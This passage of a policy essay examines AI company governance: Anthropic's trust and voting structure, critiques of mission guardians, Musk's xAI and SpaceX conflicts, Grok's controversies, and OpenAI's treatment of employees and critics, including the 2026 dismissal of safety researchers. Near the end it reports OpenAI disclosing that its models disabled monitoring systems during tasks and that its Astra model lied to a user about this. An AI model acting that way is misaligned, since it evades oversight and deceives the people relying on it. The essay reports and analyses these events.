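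Spread evenly, $450 billion would come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, of which $16.8 billion came in the last three months. Revenue is growing quickly, and it has to, because the bills will be due whether or not a model is ready. This is a structural conflict of interest that no arrangement of share classes removes, because even a trustee with no stock has to consider whether a long delay would leave the company unable to pay.

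At the end of June, the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two or three years of those average payments. It could therefore afford to hold back a model for some months.

### Insulation from investors

Anthropic's case for this structure is that outside shareholders could push it into risks it would rather avoid. Gadinis gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, they could not lawfully have refused his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than the price. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors the founders' votes would also make it harder to force through an unwanted merger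 or remove directors. These barriers matter to Anthropic because it worries about its technology falling into the hands of an authoritarian government.

But shareholders don't always push for recklessness. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, The Straits Times reported. Mark Zuckerberg, like Anthropic's founders, had enough votes to ignore them. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic is testing its models too little will be just as easy to outvote as one who thinks it is testing them too much. (Suing over neglect of the public benefit is possible, but only for holders of enough stock.)

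The structure is good for safety if the people it protects are more careful than the people it shuts out. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company around safety, which is a point in their favour. They also believe, as Morley and colleagues put it, that safety and commercial success "go hand in hand", because only a leading company can influence how the industry behaves. They may be right, but a person who believes this will rarely see a conflict between the two, and will tend to conclude that the safest course is also the one that keeps Anthropic in front. Selling shares or giving them to charity doesn't correct this bias, so someone who doesn't share the belief has to be able to say no.

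Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, and that people in Silicon Valley who are sure they are helping humanity may not ask the right questions about whether they are. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, for example if Chinese competitors offer models with fewer restrictions.

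Gadinis was more hopeful about the listing itself. He thought the questions a public company has to answer could do as much as the special share classes to keep Anthropic honest. The dispute over the trust agreement gives this some support. Anthropic left critics' questions about control unanswered for two years, then explained the three-three-one split of the board within weeks of seeking money from public investors. But the law requires a prospectus to tell investors what might affect the share price, which won't always include risks to other people.

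### Whether mission guardians can backfire

Most critics of the trust worry that it is too weak, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that bodies like it can be too strong. They write about "mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission and who choose their own successors.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well, because a company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but nobody can write a sensible bonus for benefiting humanity. Guardians whom investors can't replace also face no penalty for pursuing the mission badly. The usual conclusion is that guardians will give way when the company needs money or its staff want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do something drastic that costs investors a fortune and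 sets back the mission. They call this "double trouble", and they say it has already happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, which along with Anthropic are the only companies to have had such guardians.

The premises are mostly sound, though the one about incentives is too narrow. Guardians without a bonus still care about their reputations and their principles. Those can make them more careful, or they can make taking a stand seem more important than getting a result, a possibility that Fried and Reiter themselves raise about Ben & Jerry's. The weight of the argument falls on the two cases. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

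#### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board of 11. Unilever filled two seats. The other nine went to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it. The independent directors oversaw the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever ran the operations and finances. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The independent directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

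In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided to stop selling ice cream in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Fried and Reiter argue that leaving the territories meant leaving Israel, because Israeli law forbids a seller to serve some places and refuse others. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion.

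In June 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. It spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent company introduced a term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct.

Unilever's investors clearly lost money, though it is hard to say how much, because the company released disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement. The damage to the mission is more debatable. The directors turned a licence that the company could at least decline to renew into a permanent right, which was a defeat by their own standards. But if they had done nothing, the licensee would probably have gone on selling ice cream in the same places.

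*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, that the danger to a company with a social purpose comes from a parent company that nobody can restrain. The facts fit this lesson at least as well. A contract gave the independent directors authority over the brand, but when they used that authority in a way that cost Unilever money, Unilever bypassed them.

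#### OpenAI in 2023

Fried and Reiter describe the dismissal of Sam Altman as a second case of double trouble. The nonprofit's directors put the whole company at risk. When told that the board could not let OpenAI die, one safety-minded director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Altman returned within days, most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that "overall safety has been harmed" by the attempt to increase it.

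This case is also weaker than it looks. WilmerHale attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to lost trust, not product safety, so the directors may not have been guarding the mission in the sense the argument needs. They endangered investors but did not harm them in the end, since OpenAI was worth about $500 billion two years later.

The net effect on safety is also hard to judge. OpenAI lost directors and researchers who would have urged caution. It later gained a safety committee that has formally delayed two models, and state officials now watch the company more closely than they did in 2023. Nobody knows whether these changes would have happened if the directors had not acted against Altman, or what he would have done with an untroubled board.

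The guardians in both cases had the legal power to act, but they lost to people who controlled something the company could not do without. Unilever controlled the ice cream business, and OpenAI's staff could take their skills to Microsoft. Guardians therefore have reason to find out, before they act, who will oppose them and what leverage those opponents have. The cases support the complaint that guardians are too weak about as well as they support the claim that guardians are dangerous, and two cases are too few to decide between these explanations. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail.

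#### Who holds Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has the better design because its stockholders can dismiss the trustees, a failsafe they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that it should work mostly as a deterrent, since trustees who know that stockholders can remove them will back off before that happens. He and Reiter accept that such trustees are also more likely to do too little for the mission.

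They wrote before the prospectus was public. On thezvi's reading of it, the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them. If that is right, the trustees have less to fear from investors than Fried supposed and more to fear from the executives whose decisions they are meant to check. The power to overrule the trust would protect investors from reckless trustees if investors held it, but when management and staff hold it, it mainly protects management.

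Anthropic's employees also vote on whether to overrule the trust in favour of the founders. At OpenAI, employees helped to defeat the board in 2023, and many had a financial interest in the outcome because they owned shares. Anthropic gives its employees these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes have given up the most money. That should make them less likely than OpenAI's staff to vote for their own financial gain, but they work for the founders and may well admire them, which could still affect how they vote.

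So far there is little sign of Anthropic's trustees doing too much. The vacancies of 2024 and the appointment of experienced business leaders suggest that the trust is cautious and on good terms with management. thezvi calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such a trust could stop a scandal over executives' pay or side businesses, but its trustees seem less likely to tell the founders that they have misjudged a model's risk.

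### Safety decisions

Anthropic has made decisions that cost it sales. According to The Straits Times, it told investors in the prospectus that it had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and had chosen not to develop image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. Limiting Mythos was a clear change in safety conduct, but the model's abilities are enough to explain it, since releasing such a model freely would have risked a disaster publicly linked to the company. The decision about image and video generators is weaker evidence, because a company short of computing power might stay out of a crowded side market for business reasons alone.

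Trustees are supposed to advise senior managers on critical decisions, including those about AI's risks, so they could have contributed to a decision like the one on Mythos. If so, their power to advise didn't depend on the Class T share. Advice depends on managers' willingness to listen, so the trust would face a harder test if they were unwilling. To judge the trust's influence, outsiders would need to know whether management had already decided on a wider release before hearing from the trustees.

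In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily took its Mythos and Fable models off the market in a dispute with the Trump administration over their cybersecurity, NDTV Profit reported. The government got the models withdrawn within weeks. To force the same result against the founders' wishes, the trustees would have to win over or replace directors, with the seventh seat in doubt, and then wait for the new board to order the withdrawal. This would be slow even if the trustees were determined, and a dangerous model can do its damage in days.

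The prospectus also warns that Anthropic won't slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to thezvi, the company told investors that its plans depend on using AI to speed up AI development, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Thezvi, who follows the company closely and is often sympathetic to it, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Some of this may be because lawyers write cautiously for investors.

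Fried and Reiter themselves give a serious argument against slowing down alone when they warn that companies without guardians will rush to take whatever opportunities a guarded company gives up. If Anthropic held back for a year and its competitors did not, the world might get the same dangerous systems from less careful developers. But this argument applies to nearly every costly precaution, and the founders, who have to judge when it is valid, stand to lose the most money and influence if it isn't. The trust exists for that judgement. Its trustees, who have no shares and no career at the company, could use their right to request information to ask for evidence that a particular delay would be pointless. Nothing in the prospectus's voting rules prevents them from publishing their own view of the answer.

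## xAI and Elon Musk's overlapping companies

Anthropic's trustees have at least some say over a majority of its board. Nobody has comparable power over Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. He held about 82% of SpaceX's votes after it listed on the stock market that June. Few executives' conflicts of interest have had more publicity than Musk's. That publicity has had some effect on how his companies negotiate with each other, but the changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot, mostly followed government pressure and public outrage over its output.

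### Deals between Musk's companies

Musk founded xAI in 2023 while running Tesla and SpaceX and owning the social network X. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both purchases as deals between "entities under common control", which means that Musk controlled both the buyer and the company being bought. He is still Tesla's chief executive and owns about a fifth of it.

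Musk called the combination of SpaceX and xAI an "innovation engine" that would join AI with rockets and satellite internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Loses Steam*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) stressed that xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. Both accounts could be right. The conflict of interest was over the price, because a high valuation for xAI would favour its investors at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders.

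The listing forced SpaceX to describe its dealings with insiders. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, xAI bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla between the start of 2024 and April 2026. SpaceX's purchases from Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025. The two companies also plan to make chips together, but Electrek (2026) noted that they had not agreed on financial terms.

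The largest deals involved another director, Antonio Gracias. His investment firm, Valor Equity Partners, leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth $20.2 billion in total. xAI had paid $2.8 billion of this by the end of April. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the money from its listing, partly to repay debt held by Valor, X and xAI's investors. SpaceX did not list Gracias as an independent director, but it planned to put him on the committee that handles executives' pay and helps choose directors.

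SpaceX's merger with xAI created a different kind of conflict for Donald Harrison, a senior Google executive who joined SpaceX's board in 2015, when it had no AI business. The merger put him on the board of a company that competes with Google's Gemini. If he counts as an officer of Google under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, he may have until February 2027 to give up one of the two positions, unless the companies' competing sales are small enough for an exception. Google could also remove Grok from its app store, so Harrison works for one of the few companies able to punish xAI quickly.

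### Why shareholders can do so little

Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, which have ten votes each, can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. He owns 91.6% of those shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. He can also vote 1.3 billion shares that he has not yet earned, which carry about a fifth of all the votes.

Musk earns most of those shares if SpaceX reaches certain market values and settles a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on building data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Neither award depends on safety, and the second gives him a personal reason to expand AI computing as fast as possible.

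SpaceX's charter also lets Musk run companies that compete with it. A shareholder who objects to one of his deals needs 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue on the company's behalf. At Anthropic, a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Among the shareholders named in SpaceX's prospectus, only Musk and the Valor funds run by Gracias own 3%, so no other named shareholder could sue alone over the Valor leases. Smaller shareholders can sue together if their combined stakes reach 3%.

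SpaceX promised one improvement when it listed its shares. Its audit committee will review deals of more than $120,000 with insiders, and members must stay out of decisions about their own deals. The committee's first two members are venture capitalists, one of whom spent 11 years on Tesla's board. The policy could prevent an overpriced lease, but it does not cover how xAI tests its models.

### The end of xAI's public benefit status

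xAI once had a formal duty to people other than its shareholders. Musk set it up in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, as Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported. The Decoder explained that Nevada required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report on the company's effect on society.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The public found out more than a year later. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, discovered the filings, and CNBC reported on them in late August 2025. Musk's own lawyer appears not to have known. In May 2025 he had still called xAI a public benefit corporation in a filing in Musk's case against OpenAI.

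xAI did not restore its status after the exposure, and it gave no public reason for dropping it. The nonprofit accused xAI of using the label for publicity. Managers may instead have seen it as paperwork with little legal force. Critics quoted in a video summary on Dailymotion said Nevada law protects companies from their shareholders anyway. Musk also controlled xAI, so he was the shareholder best placed to enforce its public purpose.

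xAI's loss of its public benefit corporation status is weak evidence that it became less careful. The company never published the impact reports expected of it, so outsiders can't compare its conduct before and after the change. Opponents later sued over gas turbines at a Mississippi site, which they said xAI was running without permits. SpaceX says it has obtained the permits. That dispute depends on environmental law, which applies to xAI whatever its corporate form.

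### What Tesla's shareholders and directors did

Musk himself made one of his conflicts public in January 2024, when he wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. That June, a pension fund and two other investors sued him and Tesla's directors in Delaware, according to Quartz's *Tesla shareholders just sued Elon Musk for 'brazen disloyalty'*. The investors accused him of starting a competitor and moving Tesla's staff and computer chips to his other companies.

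Mezha.Media's *Tesla shareholders sue Musk for creating a rival company* (2024) reported that the shareholders wanted the court to make Musk hand his xAI stake to Tesla. They counted at least 11 employees who had moved to xAI. Musk confirmed that he had sent chips reserved for Tesla to X, but said that Tesla's unfinished data centre had no room for them.

Most Tesla shareholders still supported Musk and backed his $56 billion pay package in a vote announced that same week, according to Euronews' *Tesla shareholders sue Musk for diverting resources to xAI* (2024). The lawsuit did not separate the companies. By early 2026, Tesla had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, a stake that became less than 1% of SpaceX after xAI and SpaceX merged.

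An older lawsuit probably had more influence. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a struggling solar company founded by Musk's cousins, without using an independent committee to judge the deal. Courts found the purchase fair, but only after years of litigation and a $60 million settlement by Tesla's directors. When SpaceX and Tesla began discussing a $3.5 trillion merger in 2026, both set up special committees, according to The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026).

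NDTV's *Elon Musk's Public Endorsement Of SpaceX-Tesla Merger Worries Insiders* reported that Musk acknowledged he could not join the committees' discussions, and that advisers were working with his lawyers to keep him out of them. He then publicly praised the merger idea, which alarmed people involved because his support for the SolarCity deal had been part of the case against him. The committees will know what he wants, much as OpenAI's board knew what Sam Altman wanted when he recommended Helion.

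Musk's financial conflict is also greater now than it was in the SolarCity deal. He owned about 22% of both Tesla and SolarCity then, so a change in the price would have cost him about as much in one company as he gained in the other. He now owns just under half of SpaceX and nearly a fifth of Tesla, so every $1 billion that the terms of a merger shifted from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's would make him roughly $300 million richer. Tesla has since moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, which makes the outcome of a lawsuit harder to predict.

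### What changed Grok

xAI published a draft of its risk framework in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for the final version. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. It published both the card and the framework on August 20. By then researchers at rival companies had criticised the omission, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. CNBC revealed the loss of xAI's benefit status a few days later, so that story can't have prompted the documents.

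xAI did make one correction after users exposed something close to a conflict of interest. In February 2025 they found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. Musk had an obvious personal interest in what Grok said about him, though there is no evidence that he ordered the change. Removing the instruction was easy for xAI and did not affect how the company tested for dangerous abilities.

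xAI made its larger corrections after Grok had caused public outrage. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, published Grok's instructions and promised to monitor Grok around the clock. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and changed the instructions again.

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and, according to lawsuits, of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users and then, in mid-January, stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing there. SpaceX later warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, as had already happened, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin.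 Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that by August SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million for legal disputes, including those over the images.

| Change | Most likely cause | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the instruction protecting Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Users exposed it | Product correction |
| Publication of Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Outrage over its answers | Safety conduct |
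| Limits on images of real people, January 2026 | Outrage, national bans and investigations | Safety conduct |
| Audit committee review of insiders' deals, June 2026 | Stock-market listing | Governance |
| Special committees for the Tesla merger, October 2026 | Earlier litigation over SolarCity | Governance |

These causes are matters of judgement, because xAI was under several pressures at once. The image scandal, the merger and preparations for the listing all fell within about six months. A company hoping to sell shares would want to end a scandal quickly even if no country had banned its product. xAI's owner is also unusual, so this case is a poor guide to how publicity would affect companies with other owners. Meta, which its founder also controls, is the nearest comparison, and legal claims achieved more than shareholder activism there too.

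### The power of governments and customers

Musk's overlapping companies can give a government more ways to pressure him. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because of alleged violations by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time. Now that it does, a regulator angry about Grok may be able to threaten a much more valuable business.

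Customers have less influence over safety than they might seem to, because if users abandoned Grok over safety, SpaceX could rent more of its chips to competitors. It already rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Three months of that rent would equal 80% of SpaceX's entire revenue in the first quarter of 2026. In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), an analyst said the capacity was available because Grok had not impressed. Anthropic could make its contract depend on xAI's safety practices, but there is no public sign that it has.

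### Whether one owner can correct mistakes faster

The best argument for Musk's control is speed. In 2023, OpenAI's directors and staff spent five days fighting over who should run the company, whereas Musk can order a change to Grok without persuading anyone. He has also shown he will admit failure, writing in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

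Musk's control of xAI does not guarantee that his orders reach the people testing its models. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleged in a June 2026 lawsuit that Musk expected proper safety testing but co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored his instructions, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. No court has ruled on the allegation. If Kim is right, the problem was a manager rather than Musk's outside interests, and an independent board with its own source of information might have caught it sooner.

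An owner with enough control to fix a product quickly can also choose to leave it unchanged. SpaceX told investors in June that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried a higher risk of explicit, exploitative or abusive content, but it was still offering both modes.

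## Pressure on employees and critics who expose problems

Most safety work happens inside AI companies, so outsiders depend heavily on people who are willing to speak. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Former OpenAI employees have risked losing their shares, small charities have faced broad legal demands from OpenAI, and three of its safety researchers have lost their jobs, though the company says their criticism was not the reason. Publicity made OpenAI back down within days over the shares, but not in the other two cases.

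### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI paid employees partly in units that gave them a claim on its future profits. Employees would normally expect to keep vested units after leaving. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or risk losing units they had already earned. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause), and people who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed.

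The secrecy made the clause more effective. When a former employee didn't criticize OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether that person was satisfied or had signed the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The New York Times later put the equity's value at about $1.7 million.

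Altman replied to the Vox article the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. On May 22 Piper published a second article based on leaked documents, including papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' units. Piper also found that the company had given some people seven days to sign and had warned one who hesitated that refusing could affect their equity.

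Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign long sets of documents prepared by lawyers. The warnings to departing employees are harder to explain as an oversight, because they show that staff were using the provision. OpenAI had never carried out the threat, but that mattered little because employees had believed it and signed.

On May 23, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the company had made the same promise to them.

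The order of events suggests that the leaked documents made a difference. Altman had apologised before the second article and said OpenAI had been rewriting its exit paperwork for about a month, so people leaving later might have received better terms anyway. But OpenAI did not release people who had already signed the old paperwork until after the second article appeared.

OpenAI could also end the problem simply by sending a letter. It would not have to delay a model, and it said it had never taken back any equity, so it had none to return. Its own staff had the most reason to be angry, since they held the same units and would leave one day. They were already unsettled, so OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid giving them a new grievance. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that both leaders of the team had left that week, and Transformer counted eight recent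 departures by people known for their concern about safety.

The episode may also have influenced a competitor. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it had been removing them from its standard agreements since June. This resembles the response of the employers Johnson studied, who fixed hazards after a newspaper reported those of a neighbouring employer.

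Ending the exit terms was a governance change, and any effect on safety came later, because people were then freer to speak. The former employees who signed the April 2025 open letter against OpenAI's restructuring could criticise the company without risking their shares, though some would probably have spoken anyway, as Kokotajlo had.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and either side in an American lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. The recipients included the Midas Project, which had helped produce *The OpenAI Files*, and Encode, a small AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring.

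Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for a California AI safety bill at the time, and Calvin said the demands also covered that bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

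Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. He pointed out that Encode had intervened on Musk's side and said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. These were fair questions. If Musk had been secretly paying charities to attack a competitor, the public should have known about it, for the same reason it should know about Altman's stake in Helion.

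Both groups said that Musk did not fund them. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had asked, he would have answered "man I wish". OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without demanding a list of the journalists a group had spoken to or its messages about a state bill. Lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get and then negotiate, so the breadth of the demands is only weak evidence that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But a charity with a few employees has to hire a lawyer to find out which demands it can refuse.

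Johnston said the subpoena also led insurers to turn down the Midas Project. A watchdog that can't get insurance against lawsuits over what it publishes has a strong reason to publish less.

One objection came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. He stayed at the company.

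Calvin said he had not turned over the messages. OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project. The restructuring closed a few weeks after Calvin spoke out. The groups continued to criticise OpenAI, and the subpoenas brought them more attention. Any chilling effect would be easier to find among groups that considered criticising OpenAI and decided against it, but nobody has counted these groups.

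Publicity had less effect here than it had with the exit agreements. OpenAI was using an ordinary legal procedure and had a plausible reason for part of what it asked for. Most of the people it had angered didn't work there, so they could not threaten to leave.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed began with a question about how its models reason. Many models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this record because it helps people notice when a model is planning to misbehave. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI and its competitors.

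In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

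On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". OpenAI then began a leak investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at 2 p.m.

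#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company said it had found a "pattern of misconduct" and that employees did not have approval to use Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

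AI companies have good reason to guard the designs of their most advanced models, and OpenAI is not the only one that does. When Anthropic gave staff of the evaluator METR broad access to its systems in October, it told employees not to share model architectures with the METR staff because of the risk of leaks. Disappearing messages also destroy the record an investigator would need. Employers often can't explain a dismissal in public without risking a lawsuit or revealing the information they are trying to protect.

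#### The researchers' account

The three AI safety researchers whom OpenAI fired all say they never gave its confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and believes it fired him for this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

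Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for her job and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Both statements could be true if OpenAI objected to what Wang read or how she used it, but the company has not said so.

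#### The dispute over METR

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR and Redwood ended up with six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

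Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the break-in, and OpenAI's investigators named him as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni. So Korbak had a legitimate reason to talk to Greenblatt, which he did on OpenAI's own Slack as well as on Signal. Whether the Signal messages broke the rules depends on their contents, and some of them no longer exist. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR has since hired him.

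#### Which account is more likely

The leak investigation followed a real news story about a closely guarded design, which supports OpenAI's account. The researchers suspect that the investigation was a pretext, and their prominence as internal critics supports this, but less than it seems to. People who worried about models hiding their reasoning were the most likely to know about Astra's design and to be talking to Greenblatt, so even an honest investigation would probably have reached them early.

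Past cases have made people less willing to trust OpenAI's version. In 2024 it reportedly dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking, but he says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi cites that history and leans towards the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons it can't share. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation file. But by the researchers' account, OpenAI did not clearly tell them which rule they had broken, and that alone would make their former colleagues nervous.

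#### What has happened since

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but the company included METR among the outside assessors it announced in November. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter. The letter asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, and thezvi called those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI meant it. There is no public sign yet that the company has issued any.

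On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. Constantin reported that they asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. OpenAI had until November 13 to answer, but no reply appears to have become public. The researchers may also have little legal protection, since a lawyer quoted by Nolan said California's whistleblower rules don't cover disclosures to private groups.

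The Hans India reported that OpenAI had also disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. These cases support the researchers' concern about monitoring, but they are not evidence of why the researchers lost their jobs.

### Warnings that stayed inside the company

Casar's letter also included an allegation that bears more directly on safety than the dismissals do. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

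If this account is accurate, it is among the clearest public examples of commercial pressure affecting a safety decision at OpenAI. The conflict of interest was structural, since the executives had reason to want the models released on schedule even without any outside investment. The public knows of the exchange only through lawmakers repeating a newspaper report, so it needs support from emails or testimony, and California's lawsuit may produce both.

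The two employees raised the problem internally, before any harm occurred, with people who had the power to fix it, as companies usually ask worried staff to do. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI replied to an earlier letter from Casar on August 31 without mentioning the employees' warnings. Congress knew to ask about the warnings only because someone talked to a reporter.

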